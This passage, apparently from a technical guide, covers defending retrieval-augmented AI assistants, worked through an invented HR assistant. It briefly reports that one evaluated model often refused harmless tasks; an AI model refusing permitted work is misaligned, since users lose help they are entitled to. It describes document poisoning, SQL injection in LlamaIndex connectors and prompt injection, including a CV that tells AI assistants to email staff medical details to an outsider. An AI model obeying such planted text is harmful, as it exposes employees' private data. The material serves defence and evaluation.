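The attacker has to be able to write to the collection. For public sources, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. For private collections, they assume an insider. An attack on the HR assistant requires less access than an insider has, because applicants can add CVs through an upload form. If the application searches all document types together, it ranks a sentence about leave in a CV against the leave policy by similarity alone.

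The attacker also has to predict the question, though not its exact wording. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question in five ways without changing the planted texts. The attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Questions to an HR assistant are easy to predict. Employees ask about leave every December, and an applicant can guess that an HR officer will ask who has a forklift licence.

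Some attacks don't target particular questions. Xu and colleagues describe one, Topic-FlipRAG, that shifts the answers to many questions on a topic towards one opinion. Nearly half of the attack papers in their survey cover attacks on questions or records that the attacker doesn't know in advance. Only two of the defence papers address such broad attacks, and both deal with protecting private data rather than the accuracy of answers.

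Zou and colleagues tested whether removing duplicates would stop the attack. They computed a hash of every text, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and deleted texts with identical hashes. This did not change the attack's success rates, because the five planted texts made the same claim but no two were identical. A filter that compared meanings would catch more of them, but it would also delete genuine documents that confirm one another.

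Many applications retrieve many documents and then use a second model, a reranker, to select the best few. Judging by CRAG's relevance check, this probably offers little protection, since a reranker also looks for texts that match the question. If a search returns 50 documents, five of them planted, and the reranker keeps the five closest to the question, the planted share could even rise from 10% to 100%. This is inferred from how rerankers work, not measured.

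### Provenance controls at ingestion

A provenance control records where a document came from and uses that record to decide what the document may influence. Xu and colleagues place four defence papers at this stage. Two of them, D-RAG and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, maintain such records, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* does so with cryptographic links from the evidence to the answer. The other two trace a wrong answer back to the texts responsible, which helps clean up after an attack.

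The HR assistant could use a simple version:

1. When a document arrives, the server takes the author's identity from the login, or marks the document as coming from the public form. It ignores any author named in the text.
2. The server stores the author, date, document type and a hash of the text.
3. A document counts as a policy only after a second HR officer has approved it. If somebody edits it, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses.
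4. For questions about company rules, the application searches approved policies only.
5. If a document turns out to be false, the application suspends everything else from the same author until an HR officer has reviewed it.

Step 4 shrinks the collection for such questions from 10,000 documents to 600. It excludes the 6,400 wiki pages and CVs that employees and applicants wrote, including the false page about ten days but also useful wiki pages, such as advice on planning leave in the warehouse. The application could show these wiki pages separately and label them as unofficial.

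Knowing who wrote a document doesn't establish that it is true. An attacker who controls two HR officers' accounts can still plant a false policy, and an honest officer can approve a mistake. Restricting the source doesn't help when an officer asks about an applicant's experience, because the applicant's CV is the main source. The control also depends on the metadata filter, and the next section describes flaws that let attackers rewrite such filters.

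### One answer per document

If planted documents do get into the results, the application can limit how much each one influences the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a method called RobustRAG. For a question with a fixed set of possible answers, it works as follows:

1. Retrieve *k* documents.
2. Ask the model the question once for each document, showing it only that document. Tell it to say "I don't know" if the document doesn't help.
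3. Discard the "I don't know" replies.
4. Return the answer with the most votes.

A planted document can control its own vote but can't affect how the model reads the others. This makes it possible to prove a guarantee. Suppose the attacker plants *k*′ of the *k* documents. Among the votes from the remaining genuine documents, let *v*₁ be the number for the leading answer and *v*₂ the number for the runner-up. No attacker can change the result if:

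*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k*′

At most, an attacker can give all *k*′ votes to the runner-up, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question.

In the HR assistant example, the developer raises *k* to ten, and Marta asks how many days she may carry over. The correct answer is five, but any wrong answer would serve the attacker, including the eight days in an outdated policy.

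| Planted | Genuine votes for "five" | Genuine votes for "eight" | "I don't know" | Lead | Worst result for "five" | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Wins 7–3 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Ties 5–5 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Ties 3–3 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Loses 4–6 | No |

With three planted documents, "five" is safe if all seven genuine documents support it. Copies of the old policy or documents that don't mention the limit reduce the lead and remove the guarantee. With six planted documents, the attacker has a majority and wins even though every genuine document is right. At best, the correct answer wins against up to four planted documents out of ten, since five produce a tie.

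Most questions don't have a fixed set of answers, and a program that counts whole replies would treat "five" and "up to five days" as different. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. It counts each keyword once per reply, keeps the common ones and asks the model to answer from those alone, without the documents. If *n* replies contain an answer, a keyword must appear in at least μ of them:

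μ = min(α*n*, β)

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.2 and β = 3. With ten replies, the threshold μ is 2. If three planted documents contain "ten", it passes the threshold along with "five", and the model must choose between them. Setting α = 0.4 and β = 4 raises μ to 4 and removes "ten", but it would also remove a correct answer that only three documents contain. The guarantee from the simple vote therefore doesn't automatically apply to free text. Another version has the model read each document separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each next word.

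Xiang and colleagues tested these methods with ten retrieved documents, one of them planted. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the methods could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions. For short answers, the figure was 31–38% on RealtimeQA and 26–36% on Natural Questions. It fell to zero when five of the ten documents were planted.

A question without a guarantee may still get a correct answer, and RobustRAG performed much better against actual attacks than these minimum figures. A single planted PoisonedRAG text made an undefended Mistral 7B give the attacker's answer to 80% of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions. RobustRAG reduced that rate to 11–15%, but took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each call processed only one document.

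The method suits web search, where many independent pages may state the same fact, but a company often has only one document that states a rule. If the carry-over policy is the only genuine document that answers Marta's question, the correct answer gets one vote, the other genuine documents add none, and two planted pages are enough to win. Each document also counts separately, so one person can have several votes. The developer could allow one vote per author, but an applicant can get around that limit by submitting several CVs under different names.

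Some questions also can't be answered without combining two documents. For example, one policy might give part-time staff a proportion of the full carry-over allowance, while another states the full allowance. Xiang and colleagues didn't test such questions, but suggest splitting them into simpler ones. Putting more documents in each group would also help, but each planted document could then corrupt the answer from a whole group.

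### Filtering the retrieved texts

A filter removes suspicious documents before the model writes its answer. It can use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text appears to a language model, to detect garbled or unnatural writing. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity didn't separate planted texts from genuine ones, because the planted texts were fluent. A threshold that caught most planted texts also removed many genuine ones.

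TRIS, which Bin Munir and colleagues published in September 2026, combines three filters:

1. It converts the retrieved documents into vectors with a second embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. It discards documents whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question.
3. It asks a language model to answer the question without documents, then to check each document against that answer. It discards documents that strongly contradict the answer and show no sign of a legitimate update.

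By default, the third filter runs only when the first two disagree. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this design on 100 questions per set, with five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved documents:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers without attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
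| Correct answers under attack, without defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second filter, which alone cut the attack's success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. But it detects only one feature of the planted texts, so Bin Munir and colleagues tested attackers who know the design and reword their texts to evade the filter. The search still returned 4.97 of every five planted texts on Natural Questions, and the second filter caught almost none of them. These attacks succeeded 32% of the time with the first two filters, compared with 45% without any defence.

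Running the third filter on every question reduced this to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16–19 seconds per question, whereas the application took about 0.35 seconds with only the first two filters. An HR officer preparing a dismissal might accept that delay, but Marta probably wouldn't for a question about leave. In a harsher test with 30 questions, the researchers reworded the planted texts, varied their contents and put them at the top of the prompt. The attack succeeded for 33% of those questions even with all three filters.

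The TRIS evaluation didn't include attackers who know which second embedding model TRIS uses or what its thresholds are. Xu and colleagues report that few defences are tested against attackers who know about them, and name RobustRAG as one of the exceptions.

TRIS also needs a large set of retrieved documents. When the application retrieved only five, the attack succeeded for 85–93% of questions because the clusters were too small to be reliable. The HR assistant retrieves four, so its developer would have to retrieve at least ten before filtering. The first filter relies on genuine documents forming the largest cluster. The researchers planted up to 20 texts among the 50 retrieved and found that the attack didn't succeed more often, but they didn't test cases where most of the retrieved texts were planted.

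TRIS initially appeared to preserve far more correct answers than RobustRAG on HotpotQA (58% versus 5%). Bin Munir and colleagues then tried other settings for RobustRAG on 30 questions. The best setting gave 66.7% correct answers and 3.3% attack success, both better than TRIS, although they used a simplified version of RobustRAG. They withdrew the claim that TRIS is better at stopping attacks. Its main advantage is that it usually needs only one model call per question, compared with 31–36 for RobustRAG.

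The third filter is particularly weak on company documents because it checks them against the model's training knowledge. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training, it made no judgment on any document, so it wrongly removed none of the 50 genuine documents but also offered no protection. The model does not know a company's own leave rules either. If it nevertheless assumes a deadline of 31 March, the filter could discard the genuine policy, which gives 30 June, and keep a planted page that gives 31 March.

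## SQL injection in LlamaIndex vector stores and access to other users' documents

Marta's search is limited to approved policies only if the database applies the metadata filter correctly. The same filter keeps other people's personnel files out of her results, so a fault in it can expose them. In 2025, LlamaIndex fixed a publicly known flaw, CVE-2025-1793, that let attackers change database queries, including their filters, in several of its vector-store connectors.

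### Why the filter is an access control

Marta may read the policies, the wiki pages and her own personnel file, which make up 3,001 of the 10,000 documents. An HR officer may read all of them. The similarity score does not account for these permissions, so the filter has to enforce them.

Some filters are only search aids. If a filter for recent documents fails, Marta gets a less useful answer, but if the filter on document owners fails, she may get a colleague's medical certificate. Let *A*(*u*) be the documents that user *u* may read. In the notation of the previous section, the search should return

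*E*ₖ(*Q*; *D* ∩ *A*(*u*))

and not *E*ₖ(*Q*; *D*), the closest documents in the whole collection. LlamaIndex's *ClickHouse Vector Store*, an undated tutorial, filters this way in its example, which returns only documents whose `user_id` is 123.

Suppose the filter fails and Marta asks who can help with heavy lifting next week. The search returns Piotr's personnel file, and the assistant replies that Piotr may not lift more than five kilograms until 31 January. The answer is true, and it matches and correctly cites his medical certificate, so a support checker would approve it. Provenance controls wouldn't block it either, because an HR officer uploaded the certificate.

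The breach begins when the file enters the prompt, since even an answer that leaves Piotr out can come with a hidden leak.

### How a value becomes part of a query

SQL is the language in which applications send commands to many databases. SQL injection happens when an application builds a command by pasting in a value from outside, and the database reads part of that value as SQL. Suppose the application puts an owner's name between quotation marks:

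`owner = 'O'Brien'`

The database reads "O" as the name and tries to parse the rest as SQL, so the search fails with an error for an honest user called O'Brien. An attacker would instead supply text that forms a valid command.

One remedy is escaping, which marks special characters so that the database treats them as part of the value. Another is a parameterised query, in which the application passes the value to the database software separately from the command. Escaping is easier to get wrong because the developer has to apply it to every value that enters a query.

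ClickHouse is an open-source database that can serve as a vector store. LlamaIndex's *Clickhouse* contains the connector's source code from before the fix, and a later page, LlamaIndex's *Clickhouse*, has the code from version 0.4.1 or later. They handle outside text as follows:

| Input | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier in `delete` | Raw text in the command | Separate parameter |
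| Filter keys and values | Raw text in the query | Escaped text in the query |
| Words from the question, in text and hybrid search | Raw text in the query | Escaped text in the query |
| Optional `where` argument | Raw SQL from the developer | Raw SQL from the developer |

Whether an attacker can reach these inputs depends on the application. If the HR assistant has a menu for choosing a department, an employee can alter the request that the browser sends to the server. If the server puts the altered text into the old connector's filter, the employee could make the filter's condition true for every document. The search would then return the personnel files closest to the query, whoever they belong to.

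A model can also supply the dangerous value. *Critical SQL Injection in LlamaIndex (CVE-2025-1793)*, an AppSec Adventures blog post summarising an analysis by the security company Endor Labs, describes an application in which a model turns a user's request into the identifier passed to `delete`. If employees could ask the HR assistant to remove their own wiki pages, a manipulated identifier might delete the whole collection. Deleting only the policies would be harder to notice, because the assistant could still answer from the wiki pages.

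According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-1793 Detail* (2025), attackers could read and write data and might reach other users' data, depending on how a web application used the library. Attackers could not have used the flaw against an application that passed only fixed values from its own code to these inputs. The permissions of the application's database account also limit the damage, since an account that can only read the collection can't delete from it.

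The fix does not cover the `where` argument, which is meant for SQL. LangChain's ClickHouse connector has a similar argument. In its version 0.2 documentation, LangChain warns about SQL injection and tells developers not to let end users call this interface directly.

### Eight connectors with different faults

Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')*, an undated advisory from a security company, lists eight affected connectors. Each is a separate package with its own version number:

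| Connector | First fixed version |
|---|---|
| ClickHouse | 0.4.1 |
| Couchbase, Jaguar, Lantern, SingleStoreDB | 0.3.1 |
| DeepLake | 0.3.3 |
| Nile | 0.2.2 |
| OracleDB | 0.2.1 |

The main `llama-index` package has included the fix since version 0.12.28. Developers should also check the connector's version, because updating the main package may leave an old connector installed.

The connector for Nile, a version of the PostgreSQL database for applications with several customers, was safer than ClickHouse's even before the fix, although the same CVE covers both. In the earlier code, shown in LlamaIndex's *NileVectorStore*, `delete` passes the document identifier as a parameter, so it does not have the fault that ClickHouse's `delete` had. The database driver quotes most filter values, but the code builds part of the filter by joining strings. According to a comment in the code, this is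 safe because any unknown comparison operator becomes "=". The repaired code, shown in LlamaIndex's *Nile*, passes filter keys and values as parameters and allows only AND or OR between conditions.

Couchbase and DeepLake have their own SQL-like query languages. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-1793*, the patches for the eight connectors combine escaping, query parameters and checks on table and column names. Those names pose an injection risk only if outsiders can influence them, and in most applications the developer sets them once.

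The DuckDB connector had a related flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-1750 Detail*, the `delete` function in LlamaIndex 0.12.19 lets an attacker read and write arbitrary files on the server, and might let them run code there. On the HR assistant's server, the damage could therefore extend well beyond the document collection.

### Versions and severity

Public records differ on the earliest release affected by CVE-2025-1793. OSV's *llama_index vulnerable to SQL Injection* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory in a database of open-source flaws, lists every release before 0.12.28. OSV's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025) lists only versions 0.12.21 to 0.12.27, as does *CVE-2025-1793* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. NVD's description names 0.12.21 as the version with the flaw, so the narrower range may start there because that was the version somebody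 tested. It is safer to assume that older releases are also vulnerable.

OpenCVE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025) lists severity scores of 9.8 out of 10, which assumes that an attack can also make the system unavailable, and 9.1, which assumes that it can't. Both assume that the attacker needs no login. Only employees can search the HR assistant, so this would overstate the risk from outsiders, but 3,000 people can still log in.

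OpenCVE also records a proof of concept showing how to exploit the flaw. It estimates the probability of exploitation at below 1% and does not mark the flaw as known to be exploited. These entries do not show how many applications exposed data, since an owner may not notice that a search returned another user's document.

### A search mode that drops the filter

The ClickHouse connector can also return other users' documents without any attack. It supports vector search, text search and a hybrid of the two. In both published versions of the code, it builds the filter for all three but leaves it out of the text search query.

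If Marta searches for "surgery" in text mode, the query ranks every document that contains the word, including Piotr's file, even if the developer has set the owner filter correctly. This result is inferred from the code and was not tested. The fix for CVE-2025-1793 would not prevent it, because that fix addresses unsafe values and this query is missing the owner condition.

A simple test would reveal it. The developer creates several test employees, gives each a private document with a unique word, and then asks for every word from every account in every search mode. The leakage rate is the share of returned documents that the account may not read:

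leakage = (returned documents outside *A*(*u*)) / (all returned documents)

The developer should measure this in the search results rather than in the answers, because a model may receive a private document and leave it out of its answer. The test should also include searches for words that several private documents share, since searches for words unique to one document may not reveal the leak.

In an application that uses a document graph, a search may start from a page that Marta can read and follow a link to one she can't, so the application has to check permissions after each link as well as at the start.

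### Filtering before or after the search

Filtering before the search means ranking only the documents that Marta may read. Filtering afterwards means ranking all documents and then removing those she may not. Suppose she asks how to return to work after surgery and the search ranks the documents as follows, with invented scores:

| Rank | Document | Score | May Marta read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
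| 1 | Piotr's personnel file | 0.91 | No |
| 2 | Another colleague's personnel file | 0.89 | No |
| 3 | Sickness absence policy | 0.86 | Yes |
| 4 | A third colleague's personnel file | 0.84 | No |
| 5 | Wiki page on phased returns | 0.81 | Yes |
| 6 | An applicant's CV | 0.78 | No |
| 7 | Occupational health policy | 0.75 | Yes |
| 8 | Marta's personnel file | 0.72 | Yes |

With *k* = 4, filtering before the search gives Marta the documents at ranks 3, 5, 7 and 8. Filtering afterwards leaves only the sickness policy, so the assistant has no information about phased returns, even though the collection contains a suitable page.

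Marta is allowed to read about 30% of the collection. If permission were unrelated to similarity, a search that returns four documents would include 1.2 she can read on average, and about 24% of searches (0.7⁴) would include none. Searches about illness would return fewer documents she can read, because private files cover that subject in detail.

The application could fetch more documents before filtering. Eight would be enough here, but other questions might need 50 or 500. The number of results can also leak information, because if Marta asks about one colleague's illness and gets fewer results than usual, she can infer that hidden documents matched her question. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that use a system's responses to find out whether a particular document is in a private collection.

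The one advantage of filtering after the search is that the application can check each document against the current permissions in the HR system, while the fields in the vector store may be out of date. If an HR officer moves to another department, the outdated fields may still give her access to every personnel file. The HR assistant should therefore filter before the search and check the few results again before they enter the prompt. The second check would also have caught Piotr's file in text mode.

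Developers also need to test how their database applies filters. Some vector databases use an approximate index that finds nearby documents first and filters them afterwards, even though the filter is part of the query. A query with a restrictive filter can then return fewer than *k* documents.

### Separate collections

A software company that sells the HR assistant to other employers could give each customer, or tenant, a separate collection. LlamaIndex demonstrates this with Nile, using sales call transcripts from two companies, the IT provider Nexiv and the retailer ModaMart. The application loads both transcripts into one tenant-aware store and queries it separately for each company.

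In the repaired Nile connector, the tenant's identifier is a separate argument, not part of the metadata filter. The connector sets it for the database session and does not search without it. The search query has no tenant condition, so separation between tenants depends on Nile restricting the session to that tenant's rows. Nile, the vendor, describes this as "full isolation and privacy".

This protection is off by default. If the developer leaves `tenant_aware` set to `False`, all tenants share the stored documents, which Nile recommends only for common data. Nile says that turning the setting on also makes the store reject documents without a tenant identifier. The store can't detect a wrong identifier, so if the application files a document under ModaMart by mistake, ModaMart's users will be able to access it.

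Separate collections can also make each search smaller. The connector's PyPI page, *llama-index-vector-stores-nile*, gives the example of 1,000 tenants with 1,000 vectors each. A search for one tenant then covers 1,000 vectors instead of a million.

Within a single company, a separate collection for every employee would be awkward, because an HR officer comparing absences across the warehouse might have to search hundreds of them. A better division for the HR assistant would be one collection for policies and wiki pages, another for personnel files and a third for CVs. Most of Marta's questions would need only the first, where a failed filter could not expose anything private. Questions about her own record would still need an owner filter on the personnel files.

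If the three collections share one database and one account, SQL injection in a policy search might still reach the personnel files. The developer can prevent this by giving the policy search an account that can't read the other two collections.

### Filters that the model writes

Users rarely phrase questions as filters, so an application can ask a model to write the filters. The self-query retriever from LangChain's 0.x versions does this. The developer describes the metadata fields, and the model splits each question into search text and a filter. "What did the warehouse team write about forklifts in 2025?" might become a search for "forklifts" filtered by `department = warehouse` and `year = 2025`.

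Letting the model write the filter is useful for choosing a subject or date but dangerous for controlling access. If the model can filter on the owner field, Marta can ask for Piotr's documents and the model may write `owner = Piotr`. This filter is valid and contains no SQL injection, so escaping and query parameters would not stop it. The application could instruct the model to use only Marta's employee number, but it could not enforce that instruction.

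The server already knows from the login session who is asking. Its own code should take the employee number from there and combine the two conditions:

(condition from the login session) AND (condition from the model)

The model can then narrow the search but can't widen it. It doesn't need to see the owner field, and a search tool should have no argument that lets the model specify the user or tenant.

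Small mistakes in combining the conditions can undo this protection. If the code merges two sets of search settings and both use the name `filter`, the model's filter may replace the one from the session. Missing parentheses are another risk. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so `owner = Marta AND department = warehouse OR department = office` returns every office document, whoever owns it.

The ClickHouse connector has this weakness in both published versions. It adds the metadata filter after the developer's `where` condition without putting parentheses around either. If that condition contains an OR, part of the search can bypass the filter unless the developer adds the parentheses.

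Session conditions stop Marta from reading her colleagues' files, but they do little when one of the twelve HR officers makes the request, because officers may read every file. For those requests, the server could require the officer to select an employee on the page and then limit the search to that person's file. If the model misinterpreted the question or followed an instruction in a document, it could then retrieve only that file instead of any of the 3,000.

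## Retrieved instructions that trigger tool calls: AgentDojo and CaMeL

An instruction hidden in a document can trigger a tool call as well as misdirect a search. The HR assistant can email anyone from the HR department's address, and a model that mistakes document text for a request may use that tool. The attacker needs no more access than it takes to plant a false policy. Xu and colleagues note that any attack through retrieved documents can escalate from a wrong or leaked answer to an unsafe action.

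### From a CV to an email

Ines, one of the twelve HR officers, asks who could cover for Piotr while he can't lift. The search returns Piotr's personnel file, a wiki page on warehouse shifts and two CVs from applicants with forklift licences. One CV contains an instruction for AI assistants to send staff medical details to an outside address.

The application puts all four documents into the system message. The model's reply contains a call to the email tool, with the outside address as the recipient and Piotr's lifting restriction in the body. The framework runs the function and calls the model again, which then names a suitable applicant. Ines gets a useful answer and may never learn that an email went out.

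No component malfunctioned. The metadata filter let the personnel file through because Ines is allowed to read it. The tool call had the right format, and the mail server accepted the message because the application has the HR department's password. The framework could not determine from the call whether the model had written it because of Ines's question or because of the CV.

An injected instruction can have three different effects, and a defence against one may miss the others:

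| Effect | What Ines asks for | What the hostile text causes | What a check has to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong tool runs | A list of applicants with forklift licences | The assistant sends an email that nobody requested | The name of the tool |
| The right tool gets wrong arguments | An email to the warehouse manager | The email goes to the attacker | Where the recipient's address came from |
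| Data leaves through a permitted tool | An interview invitation to an applicant | The invitation goes to the right applicant but includes staff salaries | Who may read each part of the message |

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) separated the first effect from the second in 609 attack cases. In 85 of them, the attacker used a tool that the user's task also needed, so a list of permitted tools would not have stopped the attack. The third effect is even harder to notice because Ines chose both the tool and the recipient.

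### What AgentDojo measures

The 609 cases come from AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents that read untrusted text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. They wrote user tasks and attacker goals for each, then paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

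| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. One attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The hostile text is in data that the agent reads during its task, and the agent actually calls the simulated bank's tools. Ordinary code then checks the accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got any money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

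They report three measures:

- Usefulness is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of the 629 pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect.
- Attack success is the share of the 629 pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The last two don't add up to 100%, because an agent can fail at both tasks. A low attack success rate may therefore only mean that the agent is bad at completing tasks. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it. Models that year completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks, and attacks against the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time.

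### Results for newer models

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used a later version of the test with 35 attacker goals and 949 pairs. They divided each environment's tools among two to four specialised agents under one coordinating agent. Without any added defence, the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
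| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |

GPT-5.5 was the most useful model and no attacks against it succeeded, so its resistance doesn't come from being bad at tasks in general. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite nearly as rarely as against Claude Fable 5, but Flash Lite also failed most of the ordinary tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

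Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero doesn't prove immunity, since stronger attacks might succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the whole conversation, which an applicant can't, but the organisers counted an attack only if it also met conditions for concealment.

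Even the lowest of these rates matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile CV had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who submitted 200 under different names would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Results also depend on the setting. *INFUSE* (2026), which also tests many models, reports that a judging model classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while fixed rules classified 15.4% that way. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), indirect injection succeeded in 82–91% of cases against GPT-6-generation models that controlled robots. Newer models can therefore still be easy to attack in some settings, though this result doesn't predict how often such a model would misuse an email tool.

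Attacks also tend to succeed more often when the user leaves more to the agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) groups user tasks by how precisely they are specified. On the banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time for the most open tasks and 13.9% for fully specified ones. The groups are small, but the same order appeared in most comparisons. Ines would probably take a greater risk by asking the assistant to "deal with the new applications" than by asking it for a list of forklift drivers.

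### Hostile tool descriptions

A model also reads instructions in the descriptions of its tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets an application use tools on somebody else's server. The server supplies each tool's name, description and list of arguments, and a connected LangChain or LlamaIndex application normally passes these to the model.

If the company connects the HR assistant to an outside calendar service, whoever controls that service can use its tool description to instruct the model to do something with the email tool. The application puts the description in the prompt before any tool runs, so the hostile text is present without a search to retrieve it, even in conversations that never use the calendar.

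In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location of the hostile text matters. They gave the agent an attacker-controlled tool and placed identical text in either the tool's output or its description, keeping everything else the same. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo's four environments.

GPT-5.4 never carried out the attacker's goal when the text was in the output. With the text in the description, it did so in 18.1% of banking cases, 28.6% of Slack cases, 30.4% of workspace cases and 40.5% of travel cases. Moving the text from the output to the description raised average attack success from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. It also reversed the ranking of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. A developer who chose GPT-5.4 for the HR assistant because of its results on tool outputs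 would not know how it handles a hostile calendar server.

Some defences also work in only one location. Sakib and colleagues tested three with three models on the banking tasks:

| Defence | Attack success, tool output | Attack success, tool description | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Mark outside text with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
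| Give the model fewer tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Delimiters around tool outputs don't help with tool descriptions, which they leave unmarked. Withholding tools stopped every attack, but the agents then completed far fewer of the users' tasks.

The developer of the HR assistant could instead write the calendar tool's description and reject the server's version. In the design by Li and colleagues, the agent may still see outside descriptions, but the code that authorises calls uses only a reviewed list of tools and arguments. If the developer prefers to keep the server's text, the application can store a hash of the reviewed version and disconnect the tool if the text changes. Neither measure controls what the server does with the data it receives, such as a diagnosis that the model includes in a calendar entry.

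### How CaMeL works

Filters that search retrieved text for hostile instructions have failed against attackers who adapt to them. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, therefore doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to keep untrusted text away from the model that calls tools and give it to a second model that has no tools.

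Suppose Ines asks the HR assistant to email the warehouse manager a list of applicants with forklift licences. CaMeL, as described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), would handle the request in four steps.

**1. The first model writes a plan.** This model receives Ines's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no documents. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the program might be:

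```
cvs = search_cvs("forklift licence")
names = ask_second_model("List the applicants with a forklift licence", cvs)
send_email(to=warehouse_manager, body=names)
```

The planning model never receives the contents of `cvs` or `names`, so a passage in a CV can't make the model add another call to the program.

**2. The second model reads the documents.** CaMeL's interpreter, the code that executes the program, runs the search and passes the CVs to a model that has no tools. A hostile passage may alter that model's output, but the model can only return a value, which the interpreter stores in `names`.

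**3. The interpreter labels the data.** Each value carries labels for its sources and for the people who may read it. When the program computes a new value from old ones, the interpreter tracks which values the new one depends on. The list of names came from applicants' CVs, so it counts as untrusted even though a model rewrote it.

**4. A policy checks each tool call.** Before the interpreter runs a tool, it passes the arguments and their labels to a function that the developer wrote. The function returns "allow" or "deny". For the HR assistant's email tool, the rule could be:

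allow ⇔ the recipient comes from a trusted source, and the recipient ∈ readers(body)

If a value *v* combines several pieces of data *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, only somebody who may read all of them should receive it:

readers(*v*) = readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ)

Suppose both HR officers and the warehouse manager may read the CVs, but only HR officers may read Piotr's personnel file. The list of applicants can go to the manager. If Ines had asked for a comparison with Piotr's restrictions, the policy would block the email because it would contain data from both sources.

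These steps address all three effects. The plan fixes which tools can run, the source labels reveal a recipient taken from a document, and the reader labels stop private data from leaving through a permitted tool. The last two protections depend on the developer writing suitable policies.

Some requests need a recipient from an untrusted document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the second model extracts an email address from the text of another email. An injected instruction can't change the message's subject or body, because the plan already contains them, but the recipient remains untrusted. If Ines wants to invite an applicant whose address appears only in the CV, the policy has to deny the call, require her to confirm the address or make an exception. The developer could avoid the problem by storing the address the applicant entered in the upload form and letting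 the policy accept it for replies to that applicant.

### What CaMeL costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while keeping comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% from the original evaluation. Li and colleagues later tested it with Qwen3-max and found a greater loss:

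| Defence | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 55.2% | 21.2% |
| Tool filter | 48.3% | 46.2% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 62.1% | 0.0% |

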